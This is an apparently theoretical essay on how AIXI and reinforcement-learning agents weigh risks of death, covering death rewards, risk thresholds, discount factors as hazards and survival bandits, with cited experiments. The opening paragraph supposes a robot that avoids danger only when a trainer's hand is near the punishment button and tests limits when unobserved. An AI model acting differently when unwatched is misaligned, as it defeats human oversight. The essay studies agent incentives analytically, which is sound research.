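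In Bensinger's view, training the robot by punishing it a little whenever it approaches a cliff or a volcano doesn't solve the problem. The robot would learn to avoid what its trainers consider dangerous, which may not include every real danger. It might also suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff and accept a few small punishments to find out. And it would notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, so it might test the edge when nobody is there.

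Cole Wyeth gave the best reply to the argument about simplicity in a comment added years later. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop printing, and they need no special instruction to end the percepts. Wyeth sees no reason why one of them couldn't be the most plausible candidate in some situations, although their probability eventually approaches 0, as in Theorem 11. This refutes the claim that AIXI cannot represent an end at all, but it doesn't show that AIXI would expect the end when the anvil is about to fall.

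Other commenters argued that AIXI doesn't need its percepts to end. V_V pointed out that the mixture includes worlds in which the anvil leads into a trap, where all the agent's later actions are ineffective and some other process has control. itaibn0 imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places and shares data between them. When one machine is destroyed, the agent loses its senses and influence in that place. It can learn this by experiment and generalize to the loss of all its machines.

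A third commenter, lmm, asked why the agent would care that a city had gone black. Itaibn0 replied that if losing machines didn't make its goals harder to achieve, even an agent that fully understood its place in the world would have no reason to protect them. This seems right, so the answer again depends on the reward the agent expects after the anvil has fallen.

The agent would still have to learn all this before its first fatal mistake. V_V conceded that it is unclear how AIXI would come to give these worlds enough weight when some mistakes are permanent, and suggested that people manage it through innate expectations and teaching. Cyan, another commenter, observed that small children make this sort of mistake and survive because their parents watch them. Bensinger accepted the comparison and wrote that the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death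 but eventually arrived at one.

The theorems don't settle whether it would. Ordinary safe days don't change an agent's belief about an action it has never taken, so how dangerous AIXI believes the anvil to be depends on its prior and on indirect evidence, such as damage to a camera or an arm. Wyeth reports in another comment that Marcus Hutter expects this evidence to be enough in practice. An agent can watch its own hand write, and from many such observations it will build a model of its hardware, except perhaps of the part that produces and stores its choices, which is the part the anvil would destroy.

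Several researchers have tried to model the agent as part of its world instead. Wyeth and Hutter examine joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions with the same mixture as its percepts. Like Solomonoff's predictor M, it has trouble with bits that repeat the previous one. For some sequences of actions, it fails to learn that each percept repeats the last action. The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. The most radical proposal they discuss, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, treats the agent as just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment, so the environment can overwrite the agent like any other data. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little about the agent.

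## How bad death can be when rewards are bounded

Martin and colleagues point out that death, with its default reward of 0, is the worst possible outcome on the usual scale from 0 to 1. But it is only one unit worse than the best possible life, and many agents would lose much less than one unit by dying.

Suppose a safe life gives a reward of a at every step for ever. The agent can instead take a single gamble, which kills it immediately with probability p and otherwise raises its reward to b for ever. The discount weights add up to 1, so the safe life is worth a and the gamble is worth (1 − p)b + pd. The gamble is better when p is below the risk threshold

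p* = (b − a) / (b − d)

The numerator is what the agent gains if it survives, and the denominator is the distance between the improved life and death. The discount factor doesn't appear because the improvement lasts for ever. (The weight of a one-off gain does depend on how far ahead the agent plans.)

With d = 0, an agent at 0.1 that could reach 0.9 accepts a risk of death of up to 0.8/0.9, or 89%. An agent at 0.8 that could reach the same 0.9 accepts 11%. An agent whose life gives 0 accepts any risk short of certain death for any improvement at all, since it loses nothing by dying. A lower death reward changes these thresholds a great deal:

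| Change in living reward | d = 0 | d = −10 | d = −99 | d = −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 11% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 89% | 7.3% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 9.1% | 1% | 0.1% |

The agent at 0.1 accepts a 1 in 14 chance of dying even when the death reward is −10 and living rewards are between 0 and 1.

Decision theorists measure utility in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. On the agent's scale, death is at the bottom, the improved life is at the top, and the safe life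 is 1 − p* of the way up.

A designer can also derive the death reward from a judgement about risk. If the designer thinks that a lasting rise in reward from 0.5 to 0.6 justifies at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the agent, solving the formula for d gives 0.6 − 0.1/0.0001, or −999.4. This value then determines how the agent weighs every other risk of death.

### A cap on the risk an agent accepts

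The threshold is highest when the agent goes from the lowest living reward, r_min, to the highest, r_max. To make sure that the agent never accepts a risk above p for a lasting gain, the designer therefore needs

d ≤ r_max − (r_max − r_min) / p

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a cap of 1%, d can be at most 1 − 1/0.01 = −99.

The designer can get the same behaviour without negative rewards. Multiplying every reward, including d, by 0.01 and then adding 0.99 moves d from −99 to 0 and the living rewards into the range from 0.99 to 1, but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A 1% cap is therefore equivalent to putting the living rewards in the top 1% of the scale and death at the bottom. The agent that was at 0.1 and could reach 0.9 is now at 0.991 and could reach 0.999, so its threshold is 0.008/0.999, still 0.8%. This version suits theorems that assume rewards between 0 and 1.

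The cap also applies to whole policies. If every living reward lies between r_min and r_max, a policy's value exceeds d by at least (r_min − d)L and at most (r_max − d)L, where L is its expected discounted lifetime. Under the cap rule, r_min − d is at least (1 − p)(r_max − d), so the agent never chooses a policy whose L is more than a fraction p below the largest available. With γ = 0.99, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death at every step reduces L by only 0.99%. An agent with a 1% cap may therefore accept this hazard for ever if the reward is good enough, although it is then certain to die eventually.

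The rule holds only if rewards have an upper limit. An agent receiving 0.1 per step with d = −99 would accept a 99% risk of death to get 10,000 per step. If possible gains have no limit, no finite death reward caps the risk the agent will accept.

Lowering the death reward d also means the agent must estimate values more precisely. Suppose an agent can estimate values only to within 1% of the distance between death and the best life. If the living rewards all lie within the top 1% of that distance, the agent cannot reliably tell the best life from the worst. Algorithms can approach only slightly suboptimal versions of AIXI, and the error these versions allow must shrink as d falls.

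### An infinite penalty

A designer who wants the agent to accept no risk of death might set d to minus infinity. This works for AIμ if at least one policy carries no risk. If every policy carries some risk, they all have a value of minus infinity, and AIμ has no reason to prefer a 1% chance of death to a 99% chance.

If death counts as an infinite loss, every action has an infinite expected loss for AIXI, so all its actions tie. For every history, its mixture contains a program that prints that history and then stops, whatever the agent does next. The program's weight may be tiny, but it is positive, so AIXI assigns every action a positive probability of death.

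If a designer represents death as a death state, removing the stopping programs would not help, because other programs in the mixture print the death percept next. Experience doesn't help either, because AIXI's estimated risk of death tends to 0 as it survives but never reaches 0 in a finite number of steps.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, produce a similar paralysis in a different way. They consider an agent that cares only about its first m steps and choose an unusual universal computer that uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all programs, the first m percepts no longer depend on what the agent does, so every policy is optimal and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. They admit that this computer is unnatural, but an infinite death penalty has the same effect with any universal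 computer.

A huge finite penalty avoids the tie, but with d = −1,000,000, a one-in-a-million difference in the estimated probability of immediate death outweighs the difference between the worst life and the best. If much of AIXI's missing probability has nothing to do with danger, as Wyeth argues, an agent with this penalty would choose its actions mainly by which programs happen to be short.

### Putting survival first

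The infinite penalty fails because it violates the continuity axiom, one of the four conditions on preferences from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the maximisation of expected utility. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. The axiom requires some probability at which they are indifferent between B for certain and a lottery between A and C. An agent with a finite death reward satisfies the axiom. If B is a safe life, A a better one and C death, the agent is indifferent when the probability of death is p*. If the penalty is infinite, no such probability exists.

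Many people think that the continuity axiom is wrong about death. Stefánsson writes in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that the axiom entails that no outcome is so bad that one should refuse to risk it for a high enough chance of a marginal improvement. He cites an example from Luce and Raiffa in which someone with a high level of well-being can risk death for a marginally better life. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) say in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* that practically every decision theory textbook mentions this kind of objection. They also give a typical answer, which appeals to extremely small risks.

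Everyday behaviour seems to support that answer. Stefánsson describes someone who drops a £5 note before crossing a street and goes back for it, at a small risk of being killed by a car. He adds that people taking such risks doesn't show that refusing them would be irrational.

His own argument is about whether someone can accept ordinary trade-offs and still refuse this one. Suppose a person ranks all outcomes from best to worst, in small steps. They are indifferent between any outcome and some lottery between the next better and the next worse one. They also accept that a somewhat lower chance of the bad prize in a lottery can make up for that prize being slightly worse. They would then exchange the second-best outcome for a lottery between the best and the third-best. They would also accept the fourth-best in place of the third-best at a lower probability, and so on down the ranking. They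 end up willing to exchange the second-best outcome for a lottery between the best outcome and the worst, which may be death.

Refusing that lottery requires rejecting some step in the chain. Stefánsson shows that one can consistently accept both kinds of trade-off among ordinary outcomes and stop before the catastrophic ones. For a reward-maximising agent, the natural place to stop is between death and the lowest reward it can receive while alive.

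In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) work out what an agent with such a break would maximise. They assume one infinitely bad outcome, so that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than any lottery without it, and prove that this violates continuity. If p and q are safe lotteries and p is better than q, mixing p with any chance of the bad outcome makes it worse than q, so no mixture of p and the bad outcome is exactly as good as q.

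The other three conditions can still hold, in which case a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954 applies. The agent's utility becomes a list of numbers instead of a single one, and the agent compares two options by the first number on which they differ. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough when there is a single infinitely bad outcome. The first is the probability of avoiding that outcome, minus 1, and the second is ordinary expected reward. The agent considers reward only if both options have exactly the same probability of avoiding the bad outcome.

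They compare this rule with two more common ones in a path-planning example, where the shortest way to a target crosses an unsafe region. An agent with a finite penalty for risk cuts through part of the region, and so does an agent that minimises path length subject to a risk limit above zero. The agent that puts safety first goes around. A limit on risk can also require the agent to randomise. If the limit is 1% and the only worthwhile gamble has a 2% risk, the agent does best by taking the gamble half the time. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the safety-first agent never needs to randomise, but their proof assumes that it discounts safety as well as reward, so a distant disaster counts for less than a near one.

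Safety first is a poor rule for AIXI. It breaks the ties that an infinite penalty creates, because the agent compares the probabilities of survival directly. But two actions in AIXI's mixture will hardly ever have exactly the same probability of survival, so the reward will hardly ever matter. If one action gives a reward of 1 per step forever and another gives 0, AIXI will choose the second even if its estimated risk of death is lower by only one in a trillion. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is appropriate only when the two goals can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

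In a known environment, a finite penalty can sometimes have the same effect. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the expected discounted lifetimes of any two policies are either equal or at least 0.001 apart. If d = −1,000, the longer-lived policy is always better, because the death reward gives it an advantage of at least 1, which exceeds anything the other policy can earn while alive. For AIXI, there is no such minimum difference, because it considers infinitely many environments.

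### Death and other traps

Lowering d makes the agent more cautious about death but not about other traps, such as hell, which gives a reward of 0 forever. If d is 0, the agent accepts the same risk of death as of hell. If d is −99, an agent that gets a reward of 0.1 and could reach 0.9 accepts only a 0.8% risk of death but still accepts an 89% risk of hell. A robot's owner may not care much whether the robot is destroyed or just never does anything useful again.

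An agent with a low death reward may even choose hell to avoid death. Suppose it must choose between an action that leads to hell for certain and one that kills it with probability 2% and otherwise gives the highest reward, 1, for ever. With d = −99, the second action is worth 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, so the agent goes to hell. With d = 0, the second action is worth 0.98, so the agent takes it. Choosing hell is what the designer asked for, because the 1% cap means the agent should refuse a 2% risk of death whatever the alternative.

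If living rewards can be negative, some traps, such as one that gives a reward of −1 forever, are worse than death at the default reward of 0. The risk threshold for a trap is the threshold for death with d replaced by the trap's reward, so the agent whose current reward is 0.1 accepts an 89% risk of death but only a 42% risk of this trap. If it sees the trap coming and has no better way out, it kills itself before entering, but once inside it may no longer be able to.

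To cap the risk of every trap, the designer would have to make each trap's reward as low as death's. The designer can do this only for traps they can recognise and whose rewards they control.

The threshold also shows how strongly the dogmatic prior holds an agent to a policy. Leike and Hutter combine AIXI's ordinary mixture with a candidate in which any departure from the policy leads to hell, at relative weights of ε to 1. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that departing leads to hell. Even if the ordinary mixture predicted the full reward of 1 after a departure, departing would be worth less than 0.01, so the agent follows the policy until it expects the policy to earn less than about 0.01 per step.

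Such beliefs affect the agent's behaviour much more when the death reward is low. Suppose the added candidate killed the agent instead of sending it to hell, and d were −99. A weight of just over 1% on this candidate would be enough to keep the agent on a policy that gives a reward of 0 at every step, even if the agent were sure that departing would otherwise bring the full reward. With d = 0, the same weight would have almost no effect.

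### A large penalty and a wrong prior

The cap limits the risk an agent believes it is taking, but the real risk may be different. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested what happens when the agent's beliefs are badly wrong. Their agents repeatedly choose between two slot-machine arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only rewards. In a risky world, the better arm is also a trap that sometimes gives −1,000 instead of its usual reward. The reported losses are consistent with a trap that goes off on 1 pull in 100, over runs of 100 pulls.

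The experiment compares ordinary Bayesian agents with an infra-Bayesian agent based on Kosoy's theory. The Bayesian agents below always pull the arm that currently looks best. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, and chooses the arm with the best worst case across the two kinds of world. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with one that knows everything about the world.

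| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |

The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior keeps pulling the trapped arm despite the penalty of −1,000. Once an agent knows that this arm pays 0.7 and the other pays 0.3, and gives probability α to the world being risky, it values a pull of the trapped arm at 0.7 − 10α. It therefore avoids that arm only if α is above 4%. At 1%, the trapped arm looks twice as good as the safe one. Each pull without a disaster then lowers α, as survival does for an agent that could die. An agent that pulled the trapped arm 100 times would set off the trap in 63% of runs, so the 65%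 rate suggests that this agent's beliefs did almost nothing to reduce the risk.

A larger penalty would have made up for the wrong prior. By the same calculation, an agent with a 1% prior avoids the trapped arm if the penalty is more than 4,000, while an agent with the correct 99% prior needs only about 40. The penalty in the experiment is about 25 times what the well-informed agent needs, but only a quarter of what the misinformed one needs. In general, if an agent underestimates a danger by a factor of 100, the penalty has to be about 100 times larger.

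Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a candidate world at random according to its current weights and acts as if that world were the true one. With the wrong prior, this barely lowered the catastrophe rate, which was still 64.5%. With the correct prior, it raised the rate from 4% to 7.5%.

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well in the risky worlds as the Bayesian agent with the correct prior, but it does worse when most worlds are safe. It then pulls the worse arm almost every time and loses 39.6 in the median run, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate of 1.5% adds an average loss of about 15 per run, at 1,000 per catastrophe. The infra-Bayesian agent still loses more, so its caution is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is considerably worse than −1,000 or risky worlds are more common.

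These experiments are very small, and a prior of 1% when the truth is 99% is an extreme case. The trap is also milder than death, because an agent that triggers it survives and can learn to switch to the other arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also has an advantage, because its designers built in the possibility that the better arm might be a trap. An agent that considered only safe worlds would pull the better arm under either rule, however large the penalty.

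## How the planning horizon changes the risks an agent accepts

The discount factor does not affect the risk threshold for a lasting gain, but it strongly affects the threshold for a gain that lasts one step.

### Gains that pass and gains that last

Suppose an agent receives a reward of a at every step, and one action adds a one-off gain g to the next reward. Once that reward has arrived, the agent dies with probability p. Playing safe is worth a, and the risky action is worth

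(1 − γ)(a + g) + γ[(1 − p)a + pd]

The gain adds (1 − γ)g to the value, and the risk subtracts γp(a − d). The two are equal at

p* = g(1 − γ) / (γ(a − d))

If a and g are both 0.5 and d is 0, the agent accepts an 11% risk of death at γ = 0.9, 1% at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999. The accepted risk falls because the agent weighs one extra reward now against the loss of all later rewards. Together, those later rewards have γ/(1 − γ) times the weight of the next one, which is 9, 99 and 999 times in these three cases.

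If γ is below g/(g + a − d), the threshold exceeds 1 and the agent accepts certain death. That is why AIμ, with γ = 0.9, preferred a reward of 1 followed by death to a reward of 0.05 for ever. It would have chosen the smaller reward if γ had been above 0.95.

The threshold is the same if the agent gets the offer at every step. At γ = 0.99, an agent that can take a gamble with just under a 1% risk of death at every step takes it every time and lives for about 100 steps on average. Caution about each gamble therefore only keeps the agent's expected life about as long as its planning horizon.

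Most gains are neither momentary nor permanent. Suppose the gain lasts for m steps, and death, if it comes, strikes before the first reward, as in the perilous environment. The threshold is then

p* = g(1 − γᵐ) / (a − d + g(1 − γᵐ))

With a = g = 0.5 and d = 0, this gives:

| Duration of the gain | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 9.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 steps | 50% | 39% | 8.7% |
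| For ever | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A long horizon stops an agent from recklessly risking death for temporary rewards, but it doesn't make the agent more cautious when the gain would last. This matters for exploration, because an agent explores to find something it can keep using.

A more patient agent can accept a greater risk of death in order to explore. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step and could instead spend 50 steps at a reward of 0 on an experiment that then either kills it or raises its reward to 1 forever. With γ = 0.9, the agent refuses even if there is no risk, because the payoff is too far away. With γ = 0.99 it accepts a risk of death of up to 17%, and with γ = 0.999 up to 47%.

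A proof in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* suggests that patient agents also need longer experiments. Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until the agent has taken it for enough consecutive steps to cover a quarter of its remaining discount weight, and 1 after that. The agent must complete all of these steps to discover the higher reward, which takes 29 steps at γ = 0.99 and 288 at γ = 0.999. Nothing in this environment can kill the agent, but if each step carried a small risk of death, the more patient agent would face about ten times as much total risk to complete the experiment.

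An agent whose horizon grows with age becomes more careful as it gets older. Under Lattimore and Hutter's weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), the reward at step t has 1/t of the total weight of all later rewards, so the highest risk the agent accepts for a one-off gain g is g/(t(a − d)). If g equals a − d, the agent accepts a risk of up to 10% at step 10 and up to 0.1% at step 1,000. If it is offered a gamble with a 1% risk of death at every step, it takes the gamble at each of the first 99 steps and never after step 100, but it has only a 37% chance of surviving those 99 steps.

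### Lives worth less than death, and slow deaths

These results assume a is greater than d. When life is worth less than death, a longer horizon gives the agent a stronger incentive to die. Suppose an agent receives −0.1 at every step, death gives 0, and the agent has only one chance to end itself. To keep it alive, a designer would have to offer a one-off reward of (d − a)/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9, 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.999. The largest one-off penalty the agent will accept to die grows in almost the same proportion.

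A longer horizon gives more weight to the distant future, so its effect depends on what that future is like. The earlier agent with γ = 0.9 accepted six steps at −1 in exchange for +1 at every step afterwards. With γ = 0.99 it would accept 68. A longer horizon has the opposite effect when the good steps come first. Suppose life gives +1 for 20 steps and −1 for ever afterwards, and the agent can die only now. With γ = 0.9 its life is worth 0.76, so it lives. With γ = 0.99 its life is worth −0.64, so it dies, even though the next 20 steps would be good.

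A delay between the fatal act and the death also changes the risks an agent accepts. If the agent dies only after it has received k more rewards, the loss has a weight of γᵏ instead of γ, and the threshold for a one-off gain becomes

p* = g(1 − γ) / (γᵏ(a − d))

When g equals a − d, the agent accepts these risks:

| Rewards received before death | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
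| 1 | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 29% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 100% | 2.7% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.27% |

At γ = 0.99, the agent accepts certain death for a single doubled reward if death is at least 459 steps away, which is its effective horizon for ε = 1%. A robot that skips maintenance to finish a job sooner may be making this kind of choice, even if it predicts the consequences correctly. A designer can compensate by making death worse, but for a delay of k steps the gap between a and d has to grow by a factor of 1/γᵏ⁻¹, which is about 2.7 for 100 steps and 23,000 for 1,000.

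Some agents, such as game-playing programs with a fixed search depth, count only the next H steps instead of discounting the future gradually. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) examine such agents in *Time Consistent Discounting*. An agent with H = 10 gives no weight to a death 11 steps away, whatever the death reward. It may swallow a slow poison for a trivial gain and then, a few steps later, give up a great deal for the antidote. In the paper's example, an agent with H = 2 can collect a reward that grows the longer it waits. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, so it waits for ever and gets nothing.

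### Discounting as a chance of death

Lattimore and Hutter mention that a constant discount factor γ can be justified philosophically by assuming that the agent will die with probability 1 − γ at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

Discounting by a factor γ is exactly equivalent to not discounting but facing a 1 − γ chance, after every reward, that the process ends and pays 0 from then on. An agent facing that chance receives the first reward for certain, the second with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on. Its expected total is therefore r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which is the discounted sum. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) states this equality for every policy. An agent with γ = 0.99 thus behaves like an undiscounted agent that has a 1% chance of ending after each reward and collects 100 rewards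 on average.

The idea is older than reinforcement learning. According to *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, Lloyd Shapley required play to end with probability 1 when he introduced stochastic games, in which two players' moves determine both the payoffs and the next state. In economics, *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) traces the role of uncertain lifetimes in choices over time to John Rae in 1834, and its use in models of saving to Menahem Yaari in 1965.

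Discounting amounts to a background chance of death at reward 0, which the agent can't influence. Adding a constant to all rewards therefore changes how a discounting agent ranks policies only if its actions also affect how long it lives. The expected discounted lifetime L combines the background chance with the deaths that depend on the agent's actions. A policy with L = 0.63 at γ = 0.99 collects 63 rewards on average, compared with 100 if the background chance were the only cause of death.

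Reading 1 − γ as the background chance that the process ends at each step also explains why a death reward of d per step equals a terminal value of d/(1 − γ). After an avoidable death, the agent keeps receiving d until the background chance ends the process, which takes 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. A single penalty for every ending, whatever its cause, would not change the agent's behaviour, because the process ends exactly once under every policy and, without discounting, the penalty lowers the value of every policy equally.

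If an unavoidable hazard kills the agent with probability h at each step, the agent behaves as if its discount factor were γ(1 − h). With γ = 0.99 and h = 1%, the effective discount factor is 0.9801, and the highest risk of death the agent accepts for a one-off gain of a − d rises from 1% to 2%. The agent therefore takes more avoidable risks in a dangerous world, because it has less future to lose.

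### When the hazard is uncertain

A constant discount factor corresponds to a hazard that the agent knows exactly. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, asked what follows if the hazard is constant but unknown. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance of surviving for t steps is e^(−λt), so γ = e^(−λ). A Bayesian averages this chance over all the rates it considers possible. For an exponential prior with mean k, the density of λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k), and the average is

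s(t) = the integral over λ from 0 to infinity of (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight given to a reward falls steeply with delay at first and then ever more slowly. Psychologists had already found it in experiments with people, monkeys, rats and pigeons. With k = 0.05, a reward 20 steps away has a weight of 50%, compared with 37% for an agent that knows the hazard rate is 0.05. At 100 steps the weights are 17% and 0.7%. The average weight across possible hazard rates falls slowly because worlds with very low hazards account for a growing share of the remaining chance of survival.

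Other priors give other discount curves. Fedus and colleagues list a uniform prior on λ between 0 and k, which gives (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses a gamma prior, which includes the exponential as a special case.

As the agent survives, it lowers its estimate of the hazard. After t steps, an exponential prior with mean k becomes an exponential distribution with mean k/(1 + kt), so an agent that started at 0.05 estimates 0.025 after 20 steps and 0.008 after 100. The same learning from survival drives AIXI's estimated risk of death towards 0, but here it makes the agent more patient. As its estimate of the background hazard falls, the agent gives more weight to the future and becomes less willing to risk its life for a one-off gain. If the estimate instead concerns a danger that the agent can choose to face, survival makes the gamble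 look safer and the agent becomes more willing to take it.

People criticise hyperbolic discounting because it can make an agent change its plans. Suppose a person with k = 0.2 per day can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow. Tomorrow's $110 is worth 110/1.2, or about $92, so they take the $100. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the present values are $14.29 and $15.28, so they plan to wait. But if they apply the same curve again on day 30, they take the $100.

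Halevy shows that the reversal does not happen if the curve comes from an uncertain hazard and the person is a Bayesian. By day 30 the estimated hazard has fallen to 0.2/7, or 0.029, so the $110 is worth about $107 and the person waits as planned. Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if its discount weights at a later time are the original weights for the remaining steps, all multiplied by the same number. Updating on survival rescales the weights in this way, because it divides the chance of surviving to each later time by the chance of having survived until now.

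Halevy also considers agents that age. Suppose an agent's hazard grows by 1% per step from an unknown starting value, over which the agent has an exponential prior. If it initially expects a hazard of 5%, its estimate falls to 1.4% after 100 steps, because surviving lowers the estimate more than ageing raises it. If it initially expects 0.5%, its estimate rises to 0.7%. Both estimates approach 1%. An agent like the second becomes less patient as it ages, so it accepts larger risks for one-off gains.

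Fedus and colleagues tested hyperbolic discounting in a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends with a reward of i, so longer paths offer larger rewards but expose the agent to danger for longer. At the start of each episode, the program draws a hidden hazard from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. When the hyperbolic agent's prior matched this distribution, the mean squared error of its estimates of the paths' values was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a single discount factor. That agent still chose the right path, because its discount factor of 0.975 had been tuned for this, but its estimates for the other paths were inaccurate. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the advantage nearly disappeared, with errors of 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for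 the agent with a single discount factor.

The hyperbolic agent did better than a strong existing program in 14 of 19 Atari games. But another agent that learned values for the same range of horizons and acted on an ordinary discount factor did about as well, so the improvement seems to have come from learning those values and not from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting. This is unsurprising, because the games have no hidden hazard that changes from one episode to the next.

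The hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kt) have an infinite sum over all t, so an agent with an exponential prior has an infinite expected lifetime, even though it is sure to die. If it doesn't discount in any other way, a steady positive reward has infinite value, and no one-off gain is worth any risk of losing it. Fedus and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only finite episodes. A prior that gives less weight to hazards near 0 also solves it. For example, a gamma prior with the same mean of 0.05 and a shape parameter of 2 gives an expected lifetime of 40 steps, compared with 20 for a known hazard of 0.05.

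### The undiscounted limit

As γ approaches 1, the threshold for a one-off gain falls to 0, while the threshold for a lasting gain stays where it was. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, work with the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which makes the relation especially simple:

p* = ρg / (a − d)

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite Markov decision process has a discount factor below 1 above which any optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. For the one-off gain, this threshold is g/(g + p(a − d)). If g equals a − d, an agent refuses a 1% risk of death only if its discount factor γ is above 0.990, and a one-in-a-million risk only if γ is above 0.999999.

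A designer therefore can't choose a safe discount factor without knowing how small the risks may be. Allamigeon and colleagues give bounds on the discount factor that depend on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. They also report earlier results in which 1/(1 − γ) has to grow like 2 to the power n/3 for n states, which is about a million for 60 states. The running time of the usual algorithms grows with 1/(1 − γ), so discount factors this high require a lot of computation. AIXI's class of environments contains arbitrarily small risks, so no single discount factor is high enough for every environment in the class.

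Designers can also drop discounting and maximise the long-run average reward. Rewards received only a finite number of times do not affect this average. Suppose the cleaning robot has ten pieces of rubbish left to collect and nothing to do afterwards. Its average reward is 0 whether it collects them or drives off the roof at once. A stricter criterion, bias optimality, breaks such ties by counting the reward received along the way, so a robot using it collects the rubbish.

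Maximising average reward also makes any permanent risk of death an overriding concern. Suppose one policy gives a reward of 1 per step with a one-in-a-million chance of death each time, which hardly lowers its value at γ = 0.99, and another gives 0.01 per step in complete safety. The agent is certain to die eventually under the first policy, so that policy's average reward is 0 and the agent prefers the safe one. A discounting agent makes the same choice only when 1 − γ is below about 1 in 100 million. But an agent that maximises its average reward can still accept a single gamble with a lasting benefit, and takes the same 50% risk of death as any other agent to raise its reward from 0.5 to 1 for ever.

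If every policy carries some permanent hazard, every policy has an average reward of d, so the agent is indifferent between them, as it would be with an infinite death penalty. Bias optimality again breaks the tie by comparing the expected total of r − d over the agent's life under each policy. With a constant unavoidable hazard h, this total is finite, and the hazard has the same effect as a discount factor of 1 − h.

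Lattimore and Hutter discuss a proposal by Shane Legg and Hutter to abandon explicit discounting and let the environment supply any discounting needed. This requires the reward an agent can still expect to shrink to 0 over time, so that its total reward stays finite. Adding any positive constant, however small, to every reward the agent receives while alive violates this condition. Every policy under which the agent lives for ever then has an infinite total reward, so the agent has no way to choose between those policies.

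## Gambling near ruin when losses can end the agent

In the gambles so far, a designer could specify the reward and the chance of death separately. The two are linked when the agent dies by running out of a resource and its rewards are gains or losses of that resource. A company that loses money moves closer to bankruptcy, and an animal that fails to find food moves closer to starving. A bad reward therefore both lowers the agent's total and shortens its expected life.

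### Survival bandits

In a bandit problem, as in the slot-machine experiment of Aryal and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses among arms whose odds it doesn't know. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) adds a budget B. Every reward, positive or negative, changes the budget, and play stops after T rounds or as soon as the budget is 0 or less. The paper's main example is a medical trial in which an ethics committee decides in advance how much harm to accept before stopping. In older budgeted bandits, each pull has a cost separate from its reward, so the budget always runs out eventually. In a survival bandit, gains refill the budget, so the agent may never be ruined.

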